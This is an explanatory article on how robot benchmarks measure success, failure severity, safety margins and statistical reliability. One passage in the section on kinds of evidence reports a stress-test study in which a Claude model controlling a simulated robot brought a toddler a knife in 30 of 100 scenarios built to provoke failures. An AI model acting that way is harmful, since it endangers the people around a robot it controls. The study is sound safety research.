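# Measuring reliability, failure severity and safety margins in robot benchmarks

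## What robot benchmarks measure and what a success rate leaves out

A robot benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare the programs that control robots. Such a program, called a *policy*, turns the robot's sensor readings and an instruction into movements, and is now usually a neural network. Most benchmarks run in simulation. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests on physical robots take a lot of time and money, and that experimental noise makes them hard to repeat.

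Robot benchmarks all follow much the same procedure. Software loads a scene, say a kitchen with a glass on the counter, and places the objects and the robot a little differently each time. The policy receives an instruction such as "put the glass on the shelf" and moves the simulated robot until it reaches the goal or time runs out. One such attempt is called a *rollout* in simulation and a *trial* on a physical robot. A script then checks whether the scene meets a list of conditions, for example that the glass is on the shelf and the gripper has let go. The rollout scores 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that score 1.

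The 2026 edition of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest in simulated housework, had 100 tasks, each with goal conditions in a formal language that software can check. Each rollout had a time limit of one and a half times the average time a person needed to steer the robot through the same task. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules allowed one rollout per starting arrangement, so that teams could not combine their luckiest runs, and the organisers tested the leading entries again on hidden arrangements. They ranked entries by a *Q-score*, which gives partial credit for the fraction of a task's goal conditions that the policy met.

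Many of the policies in such contests are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering a robot through a task. Two VLAs often used for comparison are π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5.

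Teams increasingly use other models instead of VLAs or alongside them. Some use a world action model, which predicts the coming video frames along with the robot's movements. Others add language models that monitor progress and issue corrections. The gain can be large. On five BEHAVIOR tasks, *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports 7 successes in 100 rollouts for π0.5 alone and 37 for a full system of agents. Other benchmarks test language models that control the robot themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes one in which a model practises each of ten tasks five times, keeps only its own notes and code, and is then tested on ten new scenes per task.

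### Four suites and their current scores

RLBench is the oldest of the four suites most relevant here. James, Ma and colleagues (2019) designed its 100 tasks by hand, from reaching for a target to opening an oven and putting a tray inside. Papers often use only some of them. *BridgeVLA++* (2026) compares methods on 18, with 25 rollouts for each of five random seeds. Its results show that an average can hide large differences between tasks. PerAct, an older policy, averaged 49.4%, but it succeeded in 92.8% of rollouts at pushing buttons and 2.4% at placing cups.

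*LIBERO* (2023) began as a test of lifelong learning, or how well a robot applies knowledge from earlier tasks to new ones. It has 130 tasks. In one group of ten, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate and only the layout changes. A second group of ten varies the object, a third varies the goal, and the remaining hundred tasks mix all three kinds of change. VLA papers such as *Libra-VLA* (2026) use the three small groups and ten longer tasks from the hundred, so "LIBERO" in a results table often means these 40 tasks.

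RoboCasa365 has 65 kitchen tasks that need a single skill, such as turning a knob, and 300 that combine several. Nasiriany and colleagues combined the floor plans of 50 real American homes with 50 styles of fittings to make 2,500 training kitchens. They kept ten more kitchens out of the training set. The usual test covers 50 tasks, including 16 multi-skill tasks that are absent from the main training data.

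BEHAVIOR-1K is the most demanding of the four. It defines 1,000 household activities in whole simulated houses, with liquids, cloth and food that can be cooked. The yearly contest uses a subset of these activities.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers both RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K. By early 2026, the best method on RLBench averaged 89.4%, while the best team on BEHAVIOR-1K fully completed 12.4% of the tasks, as Ticong reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026). The 12.4% figure is the winning team's hidden-test result on the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025.

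The gap with the RLBench figure from early 2026 has already narrowed from 77 percentage points to about 48. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the runner-up in the 2026 contest completed 41.2% of its hidden rollouts, with twice as many tasks as in 2025 and a tighter time limit. Results also improved on the 50 tasks common to both years. On those tasks, the system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) completed 41.4% of its rollouts on the published arrangements, against 11.2% for the 2025 winner.

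Task length probably accounts for much of what remains. A person needs nearly six minutes for the average BEHAVIOR task, and a robot can fail at any step. In *LADDER* (2026), one policy succeeded in 89.6% of rollouts when the task had one subgoal, 28.1% with two and 1.8% with four. If each subgoal had an independent 89.6% chance of success, the policy would complete all four about 64% of the time, so independent failures don't explain the whole drop. A likely additional cause is that a robot can finish one step in a position from which it cannot begin the next.

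Success rates reported on RoboCasa365 do not form a single ranking, because test kitchens and training differ between papers. The best baseline in March 2026, GR00T N1.5, averaged 20.0%. By 3 October the top entry on the public leaderboard had reached 58.1%. *Axiom-0* (2026) then reported 62.3%, and *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports the highest figure, 77.0%. The leaderboard entries run in the training kitchens, as *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) notes, while other papers test in the ten held-out kitchens. Some protocols also include extra training on the test tasks. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) follows such a protocol and lists the same GR00T N1.5 at 43.7%.

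A success rate can also depend on who runs the test. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* scored 45.4% when its developers tested it on all 100 published BEHAVIOR tasks, but 32.05% in the official hidden test. The developers attribute the drop to a memory limit that forced them to replace the coordinating language model with a much smaller one. Unless the submitted policy was weaker in some other way, that change can hardly explain the whole drop, because the policy's score without any coordinator also fell, from 40.6% to 30.95%. He et al. found no such drop, measuring 40.9% in their own test and 41.2% on the hidden set.

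Fixed task sets also become less useful as scores rise. According to NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, once every system reports over 90% on the same benchmark, the scores separate policies poorly. Harder variants such as LIBERO-Pro, which changes the instruction or swaps the positions of objects, restore some of the difficulty. On LIBERO-Pro, *EmbodiedRSI* reports 86.8%, against 72.1% for the rival system Harness VLA.

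### Two glasses on a shelf

Even when researchers collect them carefully, all of these percentages measure only whether the robot reached the goal. Suppose two robots each put a glass on a shelf. One lowers it gently into place. The other swings its arm into the edge of the shelf, knocks over a jar, and then sets the glass down. If the script checks only the glass, both rollouts score 1.

A robot that stops short with the glass still in its gripper scores 0, and so does one that drops the glass on a person standing below. The table adds an invented limit of 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag) on how hard the robot may press on the shelf, along with invented force measurements.

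| Attempt | Success | Worst consequence | Distance from the 50-newton limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the glass down gently | 1 | None | 42 newtons to spare |
| Strikes the shelf, topples a jar, sets the glass down | 1 | Damaged property | 70 newtons over |
| Stops short of the shelf | 0 | None | 50 newtons to spare |
| Drops the glass on a person | 0 | Possible injury | 50 newtons to spare |

A success rate counts a success that knocks over a jar the same as a gentle placement, and a failure that injures someone the same as a harmless stop. Ranking the attempts by their consequences would give a quite different order, and people sharing a kitchen with the robot would care mostly about that order.

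*Severity* is how bad the harm or violation is, not how often it happens. The two failures differ in severity, and so do the two successes. The robot that hit the shelf achieved an *unsafe success*: it reached the goal but broke a *safety specification*, a written rule that must hold throughout the attempt and is precise enough for a computer to check. A test of the final state can miss such a violation. In a milder case from NVIDIA's researchers, a policy told to put all the plastic bottles in a bin did so but also put in an orange. Their benchmark, RoboLab, therefore logs dropped objects, wrong grasps and gripper collisions. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) also adds new failure metrics to BEHAVIOR tasks.

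Partial credit does not necessarily show how severe a failure was. A robot that shelves two glasses out of three gets the same credit whether it leaves the third on the counter or smashes it, unless the goal conditions account for breakage. A zero can also result from a technical fault. Under the BEHAVIOR rules, a rollout counts as a failure if the connection to the policy's server drops and three attempts to reconnect fail.

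The *safety margin* is the distance between what the robot did and the limit it must not cross. It can differ between runs even when nothing goes wrong. Two robots may both deliver the glass without touching anyone, one passing 40 centimetres from a person's face and the other passing 2 centimetres away. Success and severity are the same for both, but a small error in the camera's estimate of distance would cause an accident only in the second delivery. A margin is defined only relative to a stated limit, so someone has to think of the right limits beforehand. In the last row of the table, for example, the robot dropped the glass but has a perfect margin for the shelf because it never came near it.

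*Reliability* is how consistently a robot performs as required over repeated attempts, over time and under stated conditions. A single attempt can't show it, and an average over many tasks shows it poorly. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports an average success rate of 45.4% over 100 tasks. The system completed 11 of the tasks in all ten rollouts, including turning on a radio and installing a modem, and never completed 12 others. It cooked bacon successfully in two of ten rollouts. When storing food, it met 84% of the goal conditions on average but finished the whole task only once. A robot that succeeded at every task a little less than half the time could have the same overall average. The 2025 winner, Robot Learning Collective, describes a similar spread. A buyer who relied on the average would underestimate the system's reliability at installing a modem and overestimate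 it at putting food away.

Reliability applies to safety as well as to success. A robot can place a glass successfully on 95 of 100 attempts without staying below the force limit that often, and the reverse is also possible.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Engineers use three more terms to judge whether a machine is safe enough to use. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a blade, a hot surface, a moving arm, or a glass held above someone's head. *Exposure* is how often, and for how long, people are where the hazard could reach them. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A robot arm holding a glass is a hazard in both a nursery and an empty warehouse, but in the warehouse nobody is exposed to it, so there is no risk of injury.

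A 99.9% success rate isn't enough to work out the risk to people, because it doesn't show how often someone is in harm's way or how serious a failure would be. Suppose a robot drops one glass in every 1,000 it places, and someone stands underneath during one placement in 20. If the two are unrelated, a glass falls on a person once in 20,000 placements. At 100 placements a day, that is one accident every 200 days for one robot, and five a day for a fleet of 1,000. The two may well be related, since a person in the way can block the camera or bump the arm, and then the true rate is higher. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), defines safety as keeping risks within stated limits and treats it as a separate dimension from robustness, efficiency and autonomy.

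Several kinds of evidence bear on these quantities, and each has limits. Formal definitions specify what counts as a violation and how to compute a margin, and statistics gives the number of attempts needed to support a claim about reliability. Injury experiments show what a given force or speed does to a body. Simulation offers thousands of rollouts and a record of every contact, but its physics is approximate. Trials on physical robots have real physics but far fewer attempts. Deployment records can include accidents too rare to occur in a laboratory, but only if somebody writes them down. Written tests of whether an AI model recognises a hazard are easy to run but can be badly misleading. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues gave five Claude models everyday scenarios, first as text and then with control of a simulated robot. The models were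 nearly always harmless in text, but one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations when it controlled the robot. The researchers had built the scenarios to provoke failures and do not offer that figure as a real-world rate.

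## Defining safety margins and failure severity so that they can be computed

A person can understand "don't drop the glass" as it stands, but a program that scores thousands of rollouts needs definitions of "holding" and "dropping" and a condition for when the rule applies. Robotics researchers take the languages for writing such rules from software verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs against formal requirements. Some of these languages give a yes or no at every step, while others give a number, which can serve as the safety margin.

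### Checking a rule step by step

*Linear temporal logic over finite traces* (LTLf) is a language for writing yes/no checks on a trace. A trace records one attempt as a series of steps and lists the simple statements that are true at each step, such as "the robot holds an object". LTLf combines these statements using *and*, *or* and *not*, plus operators for time. *Next* means at the following step, *always* means at every step, and *eventually* means at some step. "A *until* B" means that B becomes true at some step and A holds at every step before that.

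Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, use LTLf to score rollouts on RoboCasa365 and LIBERO. One of their rules covers steady grasps:

always (grasped → (stable until released))

Whenever the robot holds an object, the grasp must stay stable until release. "Grasped" and "stable" each need their own test on the simulator's data. "Grasped" requires at least two finger parts to touch the object while the fingers are sufficiently closed. "Stable" requires the object to have shifted less than 3 centimetres and turned less than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) relative to the gripper since the previous step. The simulation runs at 20 steps a second, so a glass sliding through the fingers at 1 centimetre per step, or 20 centimetres a second, would still pass as stable.

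Software then compiles the formula into a *finite automaton*, a small set of states with transitions between them. The statements that are true at each step determine which transition to follow. The automaton for the grasp rule has three states: clear, pending and violated. It starts in clear and moves to pending when the robot picks up the glass. A proper release returns it to clear. If the grasp becomes unstable before the release, it moves to violated and stays there. The current state contains all the information the check needs about earlier steps, so the program never has to reread the recording. The program also identifies the exact step at which the robot broke the rule.

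An automaton that stays in the violated state after one slip cannot count a second. Huang and colleagues therefore pair each rule with a recovery condition, such as the grasp becoming stable again. When the robot meets this condition, the program resets the automaton, which can then count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasted.

Taken literally, the grasp formula also gives the wrong answer when a rollout ends while the robot is still holding the glass correctly. "Released" never becomes true, so the *until* fails and the robot gets a violation only because time ran out. The usual fix is a *weak until*, which is also satisfied if the first condition holds until the rollout ends. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) uses it for rules about order, such as closing a jar before lifting it. With the ordinary *until*, a robot that never moved would count as unsafe because it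 never closed the jar.

The opposite error, mistaking a slip for a release, can occur when a glass falls out of the gripper and lands on the counter. Huang and colleagues added a companion rule that requires evidence of intent when a grasp ends, either that the gripper is opening or that the object already has support. Similar repairs elsewhere expanded their 10 readable templates into 20 working rules built from 52 statements.

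Their collision rule shows the limits of a yes/no check. It ignores forbidden contact that lasts a second or less, so that brief grazes don't count. But it has no force threshold, so an arm that hits the shelf hard and bounces off would also pass.

### A margin in physical units

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) keeps the time operators but applies them to measured quantities, such as force or distance. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), explain why a yes/no answer is not enough for such quantities. If the rule is that x must stay below c, a tiny overshoot and an enormous one get the same verdict. Measurements are noisy and limits are often estimates, so the size of the overshoot matters. Building on earlier work by Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, they define a *robustness*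 value, written ρ, as follows:

- For a limit such as "force below 50 newtons", ρ at each moment is 50 minus the force.
- *Not* reverses the sign.
- *And* takes the smaller of two values, and *or* takes the larger.
- *Always* takes the smallest value over the period, and *eventually* takes the largest.

Suppose a robot sets down a glass and presses on the shelf with 0, 3, 8 and 2 newtons at successive steps. Under the rule "always below 50 newtons", the margins are 50, 47, 42 and 48 newtons, and the robustness is the smallest margin, 42. If the arm strikes the shelf with 120 newtons, the robustness is −70. Robustness is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke it. The same method works for positions. In *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), a path that satisfies the specification has a robustness of 0.1, and one that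 enters a forbidden region has a robustness of −0.05.

A robustness ρ of 42 newtons also guarantees that the verdict stays the same if the error at every moment is smaller than 42 newtons. For complicated formulas, the true distance to a violation may be larger than ρ but never smaller, as *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) explains. The algorithm of Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, computes ρ in time proportional to the length of the recording.

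A margin in newtons or centimetres can fail to reveal a timing problem. Suppose the glass must come to rest within five seconds and does so after 4.9. It may be perfectly still by the deadline, with plenty of margin in speed, but a delay of 0.2 seconds would have broken the rule. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate *time robustness*, which measures how far events could shift earlier or later before the verdict changed.

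Ordinary robustness for an *always* rule also depends only on the worst moment. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) and *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) propose alternatives that take more of the recording into account. A plain average would be dangerous, though, because it can hide a violation. With 99 steps at zero force and one at 120 newtons, the average margin below a 50-newton limit is still 48.8 newtons.

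### The Violation Severity Index

Newtons and degrees need a common scale before anyone can compare violations of different rules. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, propose the *Violation Severity Index* (VSI), which runs from 0 to 1. Each rule has a limit τ and a *severe anchor* s, the value at which they consider a violation clearly severe. The depth d of a violation is:

d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / |s − τ|)

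A rule that the robot kept scores 0. Beyond the limit, the score rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at the anchor.

| Measurement | Limit | Severe anchor | Overshoot ÷ range | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force of 201 N | 200 N | 400 N | 1 ÷ 200 | 0.005 |
| Peak force of 260 N | 200 N | 400 N | 60 ÷ 200 | 0.30 |
| Peak force of 500 N | 200 N | 400 N | 300 ÷ 200 | 1 (capped) |
| Held object tilts 21° | 15° | 30° | 6 ÷ 15 | 0.40 |

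The worst depth in a rollout sets its score. If a robot presses with 260 newtons and also tilts a cup by 21 degrees, the rollout scores 0.40, the same as if it had only tilted the cup. A rollout in which the arm touches itself scores 1, because that check is yes or no.

A policy's VSI is the average over all its rollouts, with safe ones counted as 0, so it mixes frequency with severity. A policy with two violations in ten rollouts, of depths 0.40 and 1, has the same VSI (0.14) as a policy with seven violations in ten, each of depth 0.20. Fan and colleagues therefore also report the average over unsafe rollouts alone, which would be 0.70 for the first policy and 0.20 for the second.

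The cap loses information at the top of the scale, where 500 newtons and 5,000 newtons both score 1. But it keeps one extreme reading from dominating the average, which is useful because simulators often get the size of brief impacts wrong.

### Worst depth, accumulated cost and duration

Whether a short blow or a long press counts as more severe depends on the measure. Suppose the limit is 200 newtons and the simulator records 20 steps a second. One robot hits a cupboard with 300 newtons for a single step, and another presses on it with 210 newtons for 100 steps. By worst depth, the largest excess as a fraction of the limit, the blow is ten times as severe (0.50 against 0.05). By accumulated excess force, the press is ten times as severe (50 newton-seconds against 5), and it also lasts 100 times as long.

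*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures both accumulated cost and duration, and starts counting before the robot breaks a rule. Each hazard has a signed margin, which is negative when the robot violates the limit, and a warning threshold just above zero. At every step where a margin is below its threshold, the robot incurs a cost that grows as the margin shrinks. *Cumulative cost* is the weighted sum of these costs over all steps and hazards. *Risk exposure time* is the number of steps on which at least one margin is below its threshold. If two robots reach the goal without a violation, but one skims the edge of a forbidden zone and the other takes a detour early, the one that skims gets a higher cost and a longer exposure time.

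A single score that combines cost with success counts each safe success as exp(−λ × average cost per step) instead of 1, with λ set to 1. A safe success with an average cost of 0.2 per step counts for about 0.82. Averaging over steps makes long and short tasks easier to compare, but it also means a robot can lower the average cost of a run that included a dangerous moment by waiting harmlessly for a long time.

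The right measure of severity depends on how the harm happens. A glass breaks at a peak force, while a hot pan scorches a worktop over time. Duration is a poor measure for an object that the robot has knocked out of place, because the object usually stays where it ended up, and the number of steps it spends there mostly reflects how early in the attempt the robot hit it. Fan and colleagues found that force violations typically last only one to four steps, so peak force is a much better measure of their severity than duration.

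### Margins that look ahead

The measures so far use only what has already happened, but a robot can be well within a limit and still be unable to avoid crossing it. The table compares two hypothetical grippers moving straight towards a person's hand. Each must stay at least 10 centimetres from the hand and can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared.

| | Fast gripper | Slow gripper |
|---|---|---|
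| Distance from the hand | 30 cm | 12 cm |
| Speed towards the hand | 1 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| Present margin | 20 cm | 2 cm |
| Time to collision | 0.3 s | 6 s |
| Highest speed the barrier rule allows | 0.4 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Best margin still achievable | −5 cm | Almost 2 cm |

By present margin, the fast gripper looks ten times safer. The other measures all favour the slow one.

*Time to collision* is the distance between the robot and an obstacle divided by their closing speed. It is easy to compute from positions and velocities, but it assumes that neither changes speed, and it doesn't account for how quickly the robot can brake.

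A *control barrier function* is a margin h together with a rule that h must not fall faster than α × h, where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The robot must therefore approach the limit more slowly as it gets nearer. With α set to 2 per second, a margin of 20 centimetres allows a closing speed of 0.4 metres per second. The fast gripper breaks this rule while still well outside the 10-centimetre zone. Engineers mostly use barrier functions to correct a robot's commands as it moves, but the gap between actual and allowed speed can also serve as a score. The guarantee that the robot will not cross the limit holds only if it can brake as hard as the rule requires.

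A *reachability value* is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it makes the best possible choices, usually against the worst disturbances the designer allows for. At 1 metre per second, the fast gripper needs 25 centimetres to stop but has only 20 before the limit. Even with full braking and a motionless hand, it will end up 5 centimetres too close, so its value is −5 centimetres. The reachability value is the most informative of the three measures and the hardest to compute. The standard method solves an equation over a grid of all possible states. A seven-joint arm has seven positions and seven velocities, so even ten values for each would make a grid of 100 trillion points.

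Look-ahead margins need a model of what the robot and nearby people could do next, and benchmark recordings often lack the necessary data. Fan and colleagues leave speed and acceleration out of their safety score partly because their recordings contain no people and no stopping distances. A fixed warning zone like that of Lyu and colleagues is a simpler substitute. In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, Maler recommends a similar alarm for working systems, raised when a quantity gets close to its limit but there is still time to steer it back. A zone of fixed width can't account for speed, though, so a 5-centimetre zone would trigger a warning for the slow gripper but not for the fast one.

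### From verdicts to rates

Judging each attempt on both success and safety gives four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts. It succeeds safely in 40, succeeds unsafely in 10, fails safely in 35 and fails unsafely in 15. In 20 of the safe failures, the robot never touches anything.

| Rate | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
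| Success rate | Successes ÷ all attempts | 50% |
| Safe success rate | Safe successes ÷ all attempts | 40% |
| Unsafe success rate | Unsafe successes ÷ all attempts | 10% |
| Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe successes ÷ successes | 20% |
| Safety rate | Attempts without a violation ÷ all attempts | 75% |
| Violation rate after contact | Attempts with a violation ÷ attempts that touched a task object | 31% |

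The 10% and the 20% describe the same ten attempts, so a reader has to check the denominator before comparing papers. The safety rate is the easiest figure to misread, because a robot that never moves scores 100%. Peng and colleagues call attempts without contact *vacuously safe* and report them separately. In their tests, these attempts accounted for at least half of the apparent safety of policies not trained on the benchmark. The overall violation rate equals the share of attempts with contact times the violation rate among them, here 80% × 31% = 25%. Training can therefore make a policy more careful with objects and still raise its overall violation rate, because the policy makes contact in more attempts.

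Their definition doesn't count a violation against the robot if it happens before the robot first touches a task object, on the grounds that the starting scene must have caused it. None of their rollouts had such a violation. In a home, though, the arm could hit someone on its way to the first cup, and the same definition wouldn't count that against the robot.

Huang and colleagues use a finer denominator, the *triggering event*, which is any occasion when a rule starts to apply, such as the start of a grasp. If a robot makes 200 grasps and breaks the grasp rule 30 times, it has 0.15 violations per triggering event. This ratio can exceed 1 when one trigger leads to several violations. They compute unsafe time per triggering event in the same way. Dividing by triggering events allows a fairer comparison between policies that act often and those that act rarely, but it can hide how often each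 policy triggers the rule. A clumsy robot that grasps every cup three times could have a lower violation rate per grasp than a deft one and still drop more cups.

### Choosing limits and combining them

All of these figures depend on limits that researchers choose, and if they choose them after seeing the results, they can make almost any policy look safe. Fan and colleagues therefore accept a limit only if it comes from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware rating or an earlier benchmark. Readers can then check where each limit came from, though it may still be wrong. For example, the 200-newton limit comes from a standard for contact between robots and people, but Fan and colleagues apply it to contact with furniture and objects. It may suit a worktop, but it is far too high for an egg. They also list a 50-newton limit for fragile objects, which the main scores don't use.

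It can be hard to justify a rule's numerical limit, even when the rule is easy to compute. Fan and colleagues tried to add a ninth scored rule to catch robots that pry or twist, for example by wedging the gripper under a drawer front. The rule took fewer than 100 lines of code, and checking 600 stored rollouts took 1.3 seconds. But the only available limit, 87 newton-metres, was a rating for the arm's own joints and did not apply to twisting forces from outside, so they left the rule out of the score.

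Another way to check a limit is to compare it with human judgement. Huang and colleagues ran their rules on recordings of people steering the robot, and a reviewer examined all 81 violations the rules flagged and 19 cases that passed. The reviewer agreed with every verdict. This is good evidence against false alarms on those recordings, but much weaker evidence that the rules catch every violation, because only the 19 passing cases test for missed ones.

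When rules are combined, the size of the overall margin depends on an arbitrary choice of units, though its sign is still correct. STL joins rules with *and*, so the smallest margin becomes the overall margin. Suppose a robot stays 50 newtons below its force limit and moves a nearby jar by 1 millimetre when the limit is 5 millimetres. If distance is measured in metres, the jar's margin of 0.004 becomes the overall margin, and the force has no effect on it. If distance is measured in millimetres, the overall margin is 4.

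Severe anchors remove the units, but they also determine which violations count as equally severe. On the VSI scale, moving a jar by 10 millimetres, tilting a cup by 30 degrees and hitting a cupboard with 400 newtons all score 1. Fan and colleagues state that equal scores don't mean equal harm, but averaging the scores treats them as if they did. The weights in Lyu and colleagues' cumulative cost raise the same difficulty. The benchmark OopsieVerse, as Fan and colleagues describe it, estimates damage more directly by converting force, heat and liquid into a loss of "health" for each object on a scale from 0 to 100. But someone still has to set damage parameters for each object by hand, and a broken cup and a ruined laptop can both end up at zero. Where the rules protect very different things, it is probably most honest to report a separate score for each.

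A rule can also be right for one task and wrong for another. Putting a bottle into a wine rack requires a tilt of about 60 degrees, so a 15-degree limit would fail every successful attempt. Fan and colleagues attach tags to tasks and objects, and a rule applies only when the tags match. The tilt rule doesn't apply to the wine rack task or to empty bowls, which have nothing to spill. If a simulator doesn't record the data needed to check a rule, they treat the rule as not applicable instead of counting it as kept. However, the tags cover whole attempts, so if one part of a task requires breaking a rule, the rule isn't checked in the other parts either, and real violations there go unnoticed.

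Huang and colleagues attach rules to properties such as "raw" or "fragile", so that a new object inherits the right ones. Their hygiene rule forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching clean things until it has washed. The RoboCasa simulator has no washing action, so the robot can never meet that condition. Huang and colleagues attribute the resulting violations mainly to the benchmark rather than to the policy.

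Hazards that nobody specified in advance are the hardest problem. Maler argues that physical systems, unlike some computer chips, almost never have a complete list of requirements separating good behaviour from bad, though he notes that airplanes mostly work anyway. Engineers rely on partial rules, experience and alarms, and robot benchmarks can do much the same. Broad rules, such as Lyu and colleagues' checks for disturbing any protected object, help because nobody has to predict the exact accident. Recording more data than the current rules need also helps, because researchers can add a rule later and rescore old rollouts in seconds. This works only for quantities that the simulator recorded. Fan and colleagues' rollouts include no people, heat damage or spills, so a rule added later could not detect burns or scalds.

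## How many trials it takes to show that a robot is reliable

Every rate in a benchmark table is an estimate from a limited number of attempts, even when the rules behind it are exact. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which surveys 113 methods in research on robot hands, reports that papers that state a trial count most often run ten trials per condition. Ten trials are enough to show that a robot can do a task, but they reveal very little about how often it will fail.

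### Putting an interval around a success rate

The usual model treats each attempt as the toss of a weighted coin. The robot succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability p, and no attempt affects any other. The number of successes k in n attempts then follows the *binomial distribution*:

probability of k successes = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. A robot with a true success rate of 70% gets exactly 7 successes in 10 trials 27% of the time. It gets 5 or fewer successes 15% of the time and all 10 about 3%.

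Researchers have the reverse problem: they know k and want p. They can report a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest method takes the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It fails near 0% and 100%, where safety claims usually lie. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the robot could never fail.

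The *Wilson interval* corrects this by pulling the estimate towards 50%, and pulls hardest when n is small. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), which tests policies on a physical robot, writes it out with z = 1.96:

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution directly. For 7 successes in 10, the lower limit is the value of p at which 7 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the value at which 7 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

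| Result | Wilson interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40–89% | 35–93% |
| 12 of 20 | 39–78% | 36–81% |
| 14 of 20 | 48–85% | 46–88% |
| 20 of 20 | 84–100% | 83–100% |

Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than Wilson intervals because they are guaranteed to include the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Wilson intervals sometimes include it slightly less often. For a safety claim, the guarantee is probably worth the extra width.

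### Telling two policies apart

The middle rows of the table show why success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials are weak evidence that one policy is better. Even if those were the true rates, the worse policy would score higher in about one comparison in five. Gao and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 356 trials per policy. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

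Large gaps take far fewer trials to detect. In the depth-camera experiments, one policy assembled a gear in 25 of 30 trials and its nearest rival in 11, and their Wilson intervals (66–93% and 22–55%) don't overlap. But two policies can differ even if their intervals overlap. The same policy removed the lid of a dish in 20 of 30 trials and another rival did so in 10. Those intervals overlap slightly, yet Fisher's exact test gives a 2% chance of a gap this large between equally good policies.

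Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, compared two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the second in 14, so they could not say which was better, but the policies failed in different ways. In six of its seven failures, the first policy missed the bar or dropped it early. The second always picked up the bar, and in its six failures it then moved away from the tray or put the bar in the wrong place. If the object were a glass, the first policy would be more likely to leave broken glass on the floor.

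They also argue for reporting counts as well as percentages. In their example, one policy for flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. Assuming at the outset that every success rate was equally likely, they calculated an 11% probability that the second policy was actually better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, it would be almost certain that the first policy was better.

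### What a clean record shows

For dangerous failures, the hoped-for result is zero, and the arithmetic becomes simple. If a robot fails with probability q on each attempt, it completes n attempts without failing with probability (1 − q)^n. The largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

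The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that drops one glass in every eight on average would still complete 20 trials without a drop about 7% of the time, so a video of 20 clean trials is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem.

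A single failure greatly increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies from their test results alone, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence requires 45 trials if there are no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

The same reasoning works for time instead of attempts. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. Machinery safety standards set targets of around one dangerous failure per million hours for control functions that protect people. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years for one robot running day and night. A thousand robots would need about four months, and one dangerous failure in that time would raise the total needed to about 4.7 million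 hours.

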